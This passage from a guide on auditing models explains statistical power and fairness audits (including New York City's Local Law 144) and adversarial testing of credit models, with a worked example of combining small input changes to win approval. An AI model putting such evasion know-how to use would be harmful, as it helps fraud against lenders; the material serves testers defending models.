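Here p is the approval rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. If the model really approved both groups at the same rate, z would fall outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time, and testers commonly call a result beyond those limits significant. The lender's gap is 16 percentage points and its standard error is 2.6, so z is about 6.1. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in a billion tests.

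| Invented case | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, threshold 0.10 | 700 of 1,000 | 270 of 500 | 0.77 | 6.1 |
| Lender, threshold 0.12 | 760 of 1,000 | 310 of 500 | 0.82 | 5.7 |
| Very small lender | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0.79 | 1.0 |
| Very large lender | 70,000 of 100,000 | 69,500 of 100,000 | 0.99 | 2.4 |

Raising the threshold to 0.12 brings the lender's ratio above four-fifths, but the gap is still far too large to be due to chance. The very small lender fails the four-fifths rule, but its gap could be due to chance. One more approval in group B would bring its ratio to 0.86, and even if a model approved 70% of both groups in the long run, samples of 20 from each would fail the rule about 26% of the time. The very large lender's gap is statistically significant but so small that few people would object to it.

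A compliance test is usually meant to show how the model treats applicants like these 1,500, including next month's. For that purpose the 1,500 are a sample, even if they are everyone who applied. Some lenders might reply that there is no sampling error to test, but that is true only if the question is what happened to those 1,500 people.

A significant result also can't show whether the gap comes from a proxy for group membership, a real difference in risk or a mistake in the data.

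### How many applicants a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. If the very small lender's true approval rates were 70% and 55%, a test on 20 applicants from each group would have a power of only about 16%, so it would miss the gap about five times out of six. The test's z of 1.0 is therefore weak evidence of whether the lender treats the groups equally.

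Testers often aim for 80% power. With a significance level of 5% and two groups of equal size, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 15.7 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where d is the gap to detect. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

| True approval rates | Gap | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 55% | 15 points | 160 |
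| 70% and 60% | 10 points | 360 |
| 70% and 65% | 5 points | 1,380 |
| 70% and 68% | 2 points | 8,400 |

With 1,000 applicants in group A and 500 in group B, the lender can reliably detect differences in approval rates of about 7 percentage points or more. Detecting a difference half as large requires roughly four times as many applicants.

Tests of error rates need more people because each rate is calculated from only some of the applicants. The lender's false negative rates of 30.0% and 29.9% are almost identical, but they come from just 100 defaulters in group A and 77 in group B. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 14 percentage points in either direction, and the true gap would have to be about 19 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. These data are far too limited to support reporting the groups' false negative rates as "equal".

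### Small and overlapping groups

The problem grows when a tester looks at combinations of characteristics, such as older women in group B. These combinations are worth testing because a model can treat women as a whole and group B as a whole acceptably but treat women in group B badly. But if the lender split group B by sex and five age bands, the ten subgroups would average 50 people. Comparing one of them with all of group A would reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points or more.

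Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, examined how this affects audits of medical risk models. They generated cohorts of 12,000 synthetic patients for each of 16 diseases and compared 78 subgroups, or cells, defined by 15 characteristics, including race, income and insurance, and by three combinations of characteristics. The median cell had 308 patients in the test data, 54 cells had fewer than 500, and the smallest, Black and uninsured patients, had 30.

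Their main measure was the larger of two gaps between groups, one in the share of true cases the model catches and the other in the false positive rate. According to the paper's text, detecting a gap of 0.05 with 80% power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. But its power table gives 73% power at 8,000 and 88% at 12,000, which implies a figure nearer 9,500. No cell came close to either number.

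The average gap between age groups was 0.113 and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.33 or more, so it could not distinguish a fair model from one with a serious age gap. The gap between racial groups averaged 0.274 and was significant for 11 diseases, while the gap by food security was smaller, at 0.185, but significant for all 16. The smallest racial group contained only about nine patients who had the disease, compared with 123 in the smallest food-security group.

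Roy and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap alongside every observed gap. For 12 of the 15 characteristics, the observed gap was smaller than this detection limit. Many of those gaps were still statistically significant, partly because the significance tests pooled three cohorts, so the limit is only a rough guide. Since the patients were synthetic, the study is evidence about auditing methods and cannot show how any hospital's model treats real people.

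Besides a group's size, a wrong list of proxies can cause an audit to miss a problem. The same researchers built a diagnostic to tell whether a disparity came from the model's use of proxies or from errors in the recorded outcomes. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. But when they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model's use of proxies caused the disparity, and its output gave no warning of the failure.

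### False alarms from many comparisons

Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a model treats 20 groups equally and a tester runs an independent test on each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A tester who reports only that result would be presenting chance variation as evidence of unfairness.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests and a 5% level, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% or less, but it nearly doubles the sample needed to keep 80% power.

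The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Roy and colleagues used, is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the average share of flagged groups that are false alarms. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.0050, the third with 0.0075 and so on, then finds the last p-value within its limit and flags its group and all the groups before it. If the four smallest p-values were 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.030 and the others were well above their limits, this method would flag three groups and Bonferroni only one.

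Either correction requires a count of every test the developers ran. If they looked at 40 groups and reported only the 20 with the smallest gaps, no formula applied to those 20 can make the result reliable.

Some testers would rather search for badly served groups than list them in advance. For a characteristic such as age, a search might compare everyone below 25 with everyone older, then repeat this at 26, 27 and so on. Each cut-off adds another chance of a false alarm. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids this with a single test of the whole range. The method sorts people by age and keeps a running total of the model's prediction errors, measured relative to their average. If age makes no difference, the total fluctuates around zero. If the model consistently overestimates the risk of younger people, the total rises through the younger ages and then falls, and a high enough peak is statistically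 significant. In Debelak's simulations, this test detected more real differences than a version that tried every cut-off, and both had satisfactory false-alarm rates. A tester should still use new data to confirm any group found this way.

### Methods that adapt to group size or set a tolerance

Several recent methods build sample size into the fairness measure itself. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's rate of favourable decisions with everyone else's. It uses a conventional test, similar to the z calculation above, if the group and everyone else each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions. For smaller groups it uses a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all approval rates as equally likely and updates those probabilities with the data. A computer then draws thousands of pairs of approval rates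 from the updated probabilities and records the gap in each pair. The method flags the group if the middle 95% of those gaps excludes zero. For the very small lender, that range would run from roughly 14 points in group B's favour to about 40 points against it, so the method would not flag group B.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate the smallest group in which a result could be significant. If a model refuses 30% of people overall, six or more refusals in a group of 10 would be evidence of a disadvantage. If it refuses 90%, the smallest group that could provide such evidence has 35 members, and the model would have to refuse all of them. Their paper treats the four-fifths rule as a maximum difference of 0.2 between approval rates, which is a different test from a minimum ratio of 0.8. The hypothetical lender's 16-point gap would pass the difference test but fail the ratio test.

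*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on this work with a measure called significant excess, which counts only the part of a gap that sampling noise cannot explain. It is the distance between zero and the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. The lender's interval runs from 10.8 to 21.2 points, so its significant excess is 10.8 points. The very small lender's is zero. The measure is useful for ranking well-supported gaps, but the paper also averages it over all the groups in an audit. An organisation could lower that average by dividing people into groups so small that most of them score zero.

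These methods test whether there is any gap, whereas compliance staff usually want to know whether the gap exceeds a tolerance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) sets out separate procedures for certifying a violation and for early-warning screening. Certification requires strong evidence because a false accusation is damaging, so the lower confidence limit for the gap must exceed the tolerance. Screening allows more false alarms in order to miss fewer real problems. For the lender, a simple version of the certification procedure would give a 95% lower limit of 11.6 points, enough to certify a violation if the tolerance were 10 points. At the 0.12 threshold, the limit would be 9.8 points, just too low to certify one.

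Neither procedure proves that a model is within its tolerance. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the lender's impact ratio runs from 0.70 to 0.84 at the current threshold and from 0.76 to 0.88 at the higher one. Both intervals include 0.80, so the data do not show whether the true ratio is above or below four-fifths. They would not be enough for a regulator to prove a breach or for the lender to prove compliance at either threshold.

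The lender's default test required evidence that the model complied, and the model passed only because the upper confidence limit was within the tolerance. An equivalent fairness test would require the lower confidence limit of the impact ratio to be at least 0.80. At the 0.12 threshold, that would take about 16,000 applicants if approval rates stayed the same. Few lenders would find this convenient, but without the requirement a model could pass because the sample was too small to show that it failed. The test plan should state whether a model needs evidence of compliance to pass, or passes unless there is evidence that it fails.

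### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City legally requires group comparisons for some hiring tools. Its Local Law 144 dates from 2021 and took effect in July 2023. New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it a first in the US. An employer or employment agency may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

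The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The ratios are based on the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool produces scores, the share that scores above the median for the whole sample. The law sets no minimum ratio, so under this law an employer may publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool.

The median is a poor substitute for the score at which an employer makes decisions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 and 15 of them are men, the ratio is 5 / 15, or 0.33. A tester should use the employer's threshold, as in the lending example.

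An employer also has wide latitude to decide whether its tool is covered. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors. An employer that gives the score the same weight as an interview could conclude that it needs no audit.

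### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every bias audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so they searched the websites of employers, vendors and auditors by keyword and compared their list with those of other researchers. They saved copies because some organisations replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. A team of six spent hundreds of hours finding the reports, putting their figures into a common format and checking each entry against the original.

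They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and type of job. The reports came from 31 organisations, including about 2% of the Fortune 500. The results therefore describe organisations that chose to publish, which may differ from those that did not. The lack of reports from other large companies doesn't prove that they broke the law, since some may not use a covered tool.

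In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. The 53% isn't an estimate of how many tools discriminate, because each audit can report many ratios, some for very small groups, and even fair tools would produce some low ones by chance. The law does not require a significance test, which would help readers identify the chance results.

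The data behind the ratios were often a bigger problem than the ratios. About 75% of the reports used real hiring records, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the source in the other 9%. The law allows test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, but at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores will show little difference between groups, whatever the real tool does.

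Real records also had weaknesses, because an auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data, even if its passing score is much higher than the other employers'. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in different employers' reports, all from audits by one firm, DCI Consulting Group. Pooling is a plausible explanation, but readers could not confirm it.

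The audits also calculated impact ratios inconsistently. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits included one that did. One auditor gave "pass" verdicts even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any point.

### Missing demographic data

Applicants may decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for at least some people. An auditor who simply leaves them out assumes that they would not change the result. Gerchick and colleagues tested that assumption by calculating how far each ratio could move. If x applicants have no recorded group, they suppose that all x belong to the group in question, and that the tool selected either none of them or all of them. The group's true selection rate then lies between

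selected / (n + x) and (selected + x) / (n + x)

where n is the number of known members and "selected" is how many of them the tool chose. Dividing both figures by the highest group's rate gives the limits for the impact ratio.

Suppose the lender had another 100 applicants whose group it didn't know. If all 100 were in group B, that group's approval rate could be as low as 270 / 600, or 45.0%, if they were all denied, and as high as 370 / 600, or 61.7%, if they were all approved. The ratio to group A's 70% could then be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.88. That range is wider than the confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.84, although only 100 of 1,600 applicants are missing a group. A larger sample with the same share of missing data would narrow the confidence interval but not the range due to missing groups.

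When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published ratios, 70% had a lower limit below 0.8. The method is deliberately extreme, since all the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to one group. If they instead had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share would fall to 28%. In the lending example, 33 of the 100 would then be in group B, and the range would narrow to 0.72–0.81. But people who withhold their race may differ from those who state it, and the researchers considered this milder assumption unlikely to hold.

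The lender can narrow the range without guessing anyone's group, because it knows which of the 100 it approved. Suppose it approved 60 and declined 40. In the worst case for group B, all the declined applicants belong to group B and all the approved ones belong to group A, which gives a ratio of 0.70. The best case is the reverse, which gives 0.88. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the selection rate for people whose group is unknown, partly for this reason.

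### Checking the auditors and the regulator

In December 2025, the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement "ineffective". The department had looked at 32 companies with published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases.

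This was re-performance in the conventional sense, because anyone can compare a published report with the law's requirements. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, whose employer, DCI, carries out Local Law 144 audits, describe the 17 cases as relating to audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The Comptroller's staff checked documents, so the 17 cases are not findings that any tool discriminated.

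The department relied mainly on complaints, and the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 information line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. A low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when so many calls fail to reach the department.

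The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review bias audits more closely with help from the city's technology office. It declined to examine why there were so few complaints or to investigate all the potential violations. WilmerHale predicts in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) that the department's overall enforcement will become more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine.

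### Samples that flatter the model

The audited firm often chooses which records the auditor sees. It can make its model look fairer by including more approved applicants from a disadvantaged group, or fewer declined ones, than a random sample would contain. This works even if every record is genuine and every calculation is correct. An employee can also skew the sample unintentionally by removing "incomplete" files that happen to be mostly from declined applicants.

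*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairness audit with three parties. The audited firm holds all the data, the auditor sees only a sample provided by the firm, and a supervisory authority can demand the full dataset. The authority can calculate the fairness measure on all the data, or it can check whether the sample is representative by drawing many random samples of the same size and measuring how much each differs from the full data. If the firm's sample differs from the full data more than nearly all the random samples do, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

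Small samples make this check weak. Suppose the lender supplies 150 records, 50 of them from group B. About 27 of those 50 should be approvals. A random draw would contain 35 or more only about once in 80 attempts, so a sample with 35 would look suspicious. A sample with 30 would raise the impact ratio to 0.86 if group A's rate stayed at 70%. But a random draw would contain 30 or more approvals in over a fifth of attempts, so the authority couldn't tell whether the lender had been dishonest or lucky.

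The auditor should choose the sample rather than leave the choice to the firm. The auditor can obtain a complete list of applications, compare the total with an independent record such as the number of credit checks the lender paid for, and draw the sample at random. These are ordinary audit procedures for testing completeness, and they work as well for models as for invoices. The auditor should also re-run some of the sampled applications through the production system, in case the firm supplied decisions from a different version of the model.

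### Models updated after an audit

An audit result applies only to the version of the model that the auditor tested. If a lender refits its model in March, the impact ratio measured in January may no longer be correct, even if the new version is more accurate. Local Law 144 requires a new audit each year, but Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, because the reports lacked version numbers. A change in the ratios might have come from the tool, the applicants or the auditor's choice of data.

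An auditor can extend an audit to a new version of a model by requiring it to make the same decisions as the old one on a set of test cases, but with enough cases this allows almost no change to the model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, propose a more flexible approach in which the owner tells the auditor what kinds of model it may switch to, and the auditor identifies which of them would have the same gap in approval rates as the current one. They prove that this is possible, given enough data, for any finite set of candidate models.

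Under this approach, a new version could approve different people and still keep the approval rates at 70% and 54%. The result covers only the property the auditor examined, so the new version might have a larger gap in false positive rates. The result also holds only if the same kinds of people apply. If the owner later chooses a model outside the set it disclosed, the audit does not cover that model.

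A simpler option for approval rates is to keep the applications from the last audit and run each new version of the model on them before release. Because the applicants are the same each time, any difference in approval rates comes from the model. The lender should replace some of the stored cases regularly, or the developers may start fitting new versions to them.

### When a group is too small to test

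Local Law 144 lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Published audits therefore often give no ratio for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants, or for American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. A percentage is the wrong basis for such a rule, because the size of gap an audit can detect depends on the number of people in the group. In a dataset of 500 people, 2% is 10 people, too few to detect any but a very large gap. In a dataset of 100,000, it is 2,000 people, enough to detect a gap of about 3 percentage points.

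It is better to set a minimum group size, based on the smallest gap that would matter. Roy and colleagues flag groups below their minimum instead of testing them, and stress that a lack of data is not evidence of fairness. A useful report entry might say that a group had 12 applicants, that the lender approved six of them, and that the test could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 40 percentage points or more. Writing "no significant difference" for the same group would be accurate but misleading.

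The tester can then look for more data. Since approval rates don't depend on outcomes, the lender can run its current model on applications from earlier years if the old files contain the inputs the model needs. Five years with 12 applicants each would give 60 applicants and reduce the smallest detectable gap to about 17 points. Merging several small groups also adds people, but it can hide a gap. If the model approves 90% of one group and 50% of another of the same size, the merged rate is 70%, the same as group A's.

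With only 12 applicants, an experienced loan officer can read every file. The officer can check that the inputs are correct, see what raised each score and compare the decisions with those for similar applicants in group A. The choice of similar applicants needs care. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) shows that in automated comparisons of this kind, small changes in the data can change who counts as similar and therefore the verdict. Twelve files are too few to establish an approval rate for the group, but reading them can reveal that the software misread a foreign address or treated an unfamiliar type of income as zero. The lender can correct those errors without waiting for a statistically significant result.

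## Testing with adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately chosen or altered to make a model make a mistake. The tests so far assume that applicants answer honestly, but some applicants, and some brokers who earn commission on approved loans, will look for answers that lower the score.

Testing a model on a random sample estimates how often it errs on the cases that normally arrive, but an attacker changes which cases arrive. Suppose the invented lender's model gives a very low score to a combination of inputs that only one honest applicant in 10,000 has. A random sample of 1,500 applicants would have an 86% chance of including nobody with that combination. If a dishonest broker found it and used it for 200 people who later defaulted, the lender would lose 720,000, about four times its profit on the whole test set.

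Running more random tests helps little when failures are rare. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

People also evade rules, for example by splitting a payment to stay under a limit. But anyone who reads the rule can see this weakness, and the organisation can respond by adding up each person's payments over a longer period. A tester can't find similar weaknesses by reading a fitted model and has to search for them much as an attacker would.

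### Writing the threat model

The search for adversarial inputs needs limits. A threat model sets them by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues argue that nobody can properly test a claim that a model is robust without one. The developer could dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, and a critic could defeat any model by assuming that the attacker can edit its code. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also covers resistance to such attacks but does not specify a threat model, so the organisation has to write its own.

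| Part of the threat model | The invented lender's choice |
|---|---|
| Goal | Someone who would default gets a loan |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows the model's inputs and weights |
| Feasible changes | Lower credit card utilisation by up to 10 percentage points and overstate income by up to 1,000 |
| Changes ruled out | Age, past missed payments and anything else the lender verifies independently |
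| Search budget | Up to 1,000 altered versions of each application |
| Tolerance | The attack wins approval for at most 5% of the defaulters whom the model would decline |

A lender can't safely rely on applicants not knowing its model's weights. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or none. Black-box attacks are more practical, but white-box tests show how the model would perform against the best-informed attacker. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how a defence works. They accept some secrets, such as encryption keys, if the owner can easily replace them and nobody can extract them by querying the system.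 But replacing a credit model's weights means refitting the model, and someone who sees enough decisions can estimate them.

Testers need to understand lending to decide which changes are feasible. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit how much each pixel can change, so that the picture looks the same to a person. A loan application has no such natural limit. An applicant can easily change the stated purpose of the loan but can't erase a missed payment. Some inputs also depend on others, so an attack that raises income without updating the debt-to-income ratio creates an impossible application, which a simple consistency check would reject.

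Real attackers often use crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a review of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The reviewers found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images instead of mathematical optimisation. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks or showing videos of someone else. A tester should therefore ask fraud investigators which attacks they have seen before designing more elaborate tests.

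### The worst case for the lender

The usual formal objective is the largest loss the attacker can cause within the permitted changes, averaged over the test cases:

average over cases (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here x is the original application, y is the true outcome and S(x) is the set of altered applications that the threat model permits. The function f is the model, and L is a loss that is larger when the model's answer is worse. If L is 1 when the lender approves a defaulter and 0 when it declines one, the average over defaulters is the share of them who can get a loan. A related measure is the smallest change that flips each decision.

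Suppose the lender's model is a logistic regression, a common type of credit model that multiplies the inputs by fixed weights and adds them up to get the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)). An applicant who scores 0.12 has log-odds of −1.992, which is 0.205 above the −2.197 that corresponds to the threshold of 0.10. If each percentage point of credit utilisation, the share of a card limit that the borrower is using, adds 0.02 to the log-odds, the applicant's utilisation must fall by 0.205 / 0.02, or just over 10 points, to reach the threshold.

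| Invented applicant's score | Gap to the threshold in log-odds | Fall in utilisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 0.054 | 2.7 points |
| 0.11 | 0.106 | 5.3 points |
| 0.12 | 0.205 | 10.2 points |
| 0.15 | 0.463 | 23.1 points |
| 0.20 | 0.811 | 40.5 points |

Attackers can also combine changes. A fall of 10 points would leave this applicant with a score of 0.1004 and still declined. If each extra 1,000 of income lowers the log-odds by 0.01, overstating income by 1,000 barely affects the score on its own, but the two changes together lower the score to 0.0995, and the applicant is approved. A tester who changed one input at a time would have missed this combination.

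In the invented test set, 100 applicants scored from 0.10 to just under 0.12. If all of them made both changes and their true risk stayed the same, the lender would approve all 100, including 9 who would default. Those 9 are 7.3% of the 124 defaulters the lender currently declines, so the model fails the 5% tolerance. Defaults would rise to 62 among 1,070 approved applicants, with an upper confidence limit of about 7.1% for the default rate. The model would then also fail the lender's original default test, which it passed before applicants made these changes.

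### Gaming or real improvement

That calculation assumed that the applicants' risk stayed the same, which may be wrong. Suppose an applicant owes 4,800 on a card with a limit of 8,000, a utilisation of 60%. Repaying 820 from earnings brings utilisation just below 50%. The applicant now owes less and may be safer, so the lender should welcome the change. If the applicant instead borrows the 820 from a cousin until the loan comes through, the effect on the score is the same but the total debt is unchanged.

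The applicant could ask the card company to raise the limit to 10,000, which would cut utilisation to 48% without any deception or repayment. Even then, the lender needs to know whether the true probability of default falls as much as the score does. The weight of 0.02 came from past borrowers, most of whom weren't trying to influence the model. Low utilisation may have been a sign of careful budgeting among them, but raising an applicant's card limit doesn't make them budget more carefully.

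On average, the lender breaks even if the change really lowers the applicant's risk from 0.12 to 0.10, but loses 80 per loan if the risk stays at 0.12. To investigate, the lender can compare the default rates of approved applicants whose utilisation dropped sharply just before they applied and others who had the same score. It would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a default rate of 12% from one of 10%.

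The lender could instead use average utilisation over the past year, which is harder to change quickly, or reduce the input's weight. Either change makes the model harder to game, but also delays or weakens the reward for someone who has paid off debt. A model that ignored utilisation would be unaffected by changes in it, but would probably be less accurate. How much accuracy to give up for robustness is a business decision that adversarial testing can't settle.

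### Choosing a search method

A tester can calculate the logistic model's worst case directly, because it always lies at the edge of the permitted changes. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so the tester usually has to search for damaging combinations.

Gradient-based search uses the model's internal calculations to find the gradient, which shows how quickly the loss would rise if each input changed slightly. The search moves the inputs a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, brings them back inside the permitted set if they have left it, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, works this way. Gradient-based search works well when the model's score changes smoothly, but it doesn't work directly on models built from decision trees, whose scores stay flat and then jump.

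Query-based search needs only the model's outputs. If the attacker can see scores, they can make small changes to the inputs and see roughly which ones improve the score. If the attacker sees only "approved" or "declined", they can start from an approved application and change it step by step towards the one they want to submit, checking that it is still approved. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A lender would notice 1,000 applications from one attacker, but an online eligibility checker that gives instant answers might allow that many queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real model.

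The tester should use more than one attack. Suppose one attack defeats a model on cases 1 to 30 out of 100 and another on cases 21 to 50. Each has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who used both would succeed on 50% of the cases.

### How weak attacks made models look strong

For years researchers proposed defences against adversarial inputs, tested them with standard attacks and reported good results, but others soon defeated the defences. Carlini and colleagues blame much of this on poor testing. Standard attacks suit older defences and may fail against a new one even if it is not secure. For example, a defence can make the gradient useless without removing any of the harmful inputs. In the lending example, rounding every score to two decimal places would make the gradient zero almost everywhere, but a 10-point drop in utilisation would still help the applicant.

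Carlini and colleagues therefore called for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs around the particular defence. Hardly any of the defences in a 2017 review had faced adaptive attacks, but by 2020 nearly all new ones had. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all 13 defences they examined, which had been published at leading conferences. Most of the original tests had been described as adaptive but had reused an attack from an earlier paper or targeted the wrong part of the defence. The successful attacks were simpler than the failed ones and used existing tools.

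Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) offered AutoAttack as a standard minimum test. It combines four attacks and counts a case as a failure if any of them succeeds. Its settings are fixed, so a developer can't weaken it by accident or on purpose. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard that had used AutoAttack to score more than 120 defences. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved against each defence, because AutoAttack doesn't always find the worst case. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive testing cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences.

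According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defence for systems that handle both images and text yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability.

### Attacks on credit models

Most of this history concerns images. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested models that use tabular data, including a credit-scoring dataset with 1.2 million records and 28 inputs. Their attack combined gradient search with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising candidates. The altered records had to satisfy nine mathematical relationships between the inputs. They tried the attack on five types of neural network, with and without adversarial training, in which developers add attacked examples, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data.

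| Accuracy on credit data | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, all five networks in the benchmark were about equally accurate on normal data, so a conventional test would give little reason to prefer one. Under attack, four became almost useless, while STG kept most of its accuracy. Adversarial training made two networks much more resistant to attack, did little for VIME, and severely reduced the accuracy of the other two even on normal data. For networks with ordinary training, resistance to attacks that ignored the relationships between inputs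 didn't predict resistance to attacks that respected them. A lender that tested models with an attack designed for images, which ignores these relationships, could therefore choose the wrong one. The benchmark didn't include attacks on tree-based models, which many lenders use.

The later study *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows how adversarial training can also mislead the tester. It used nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. Its gradient attacks aimed to make defaulters look safe and could change only income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance and utilisation. One attack took a single large step, while another, DeepFool, searched for the smallest change that would flip the decision.

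| Share of defaulters the model caught | No attack | Single-step attack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary training | 75.8% | 65.0% | 56.2% |
| Transformer, ordinary training | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% |
| Transformer, trained on the single-step attack | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% |
| Transformer, trained on a mix of attacks | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% |

In the third row, the transformer (a type of neural network) caught far more defaulters when it was attacked than when it wasn't. A fraudster would have no reason to use an attack that makes detection more likely. The attack moved the inputs by a fixed amount, and Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the model had learned to recognise that shift. Against DeepFool, an attack it had not seen in training, the model caught only 64.6% of defaulters.

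Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend training on a mix of attacks. The model in the last row was trained this way and has much better results, but its training included every type of attack in the test, so those results are weak evidence of how it would handle a new one. A tester should keep at least one attack secret from the developers, just as they would hold back a final test set.

The size of the permitted changes also matters. The single-step attack could move each of the four inputs by a tenth of its range. If incomes in the data ranged from zero to 250,000, an applicant could overstate income by 25,000, which a payslip would expose. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are stylised and leave out much of how lenders verify applications. They suggest combining adversarial training with plausibility checks and outside verification. A lender may reduce the risk more cheaply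 by checking payslips than by refitting the model, and a tester can test that control conventionally, by sampling 59 files.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and anyone can confirm it by running the altered application through the model. If an attack fails, the model may still have weaknesses that a different or longer search could find. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it requires that no attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of.

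An adversarial test gives a useful lower confidence limit on the share of vulnerable applicants but no useful upper limit, whereas the lender's default test relied on its upper limit. Suppose a tester picks 200 declined defaulters at random and an attack gets 30 of them approved. The tester can be 95% confident that at least 11% of all such applicants are vulnerable. The sample can't show how much higher the true share is, because a better attack might have succeeded with 150 of the same 200.

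In *TabularBench*, all five networks kept an accuracy of at least 93% under attack on the malware dataset. This may mean the networks are robust, but Simonetto and colleagues also describe the dataset as hard to attack, because it has more than 24,000 inputs and most of them are involved in every constraint.

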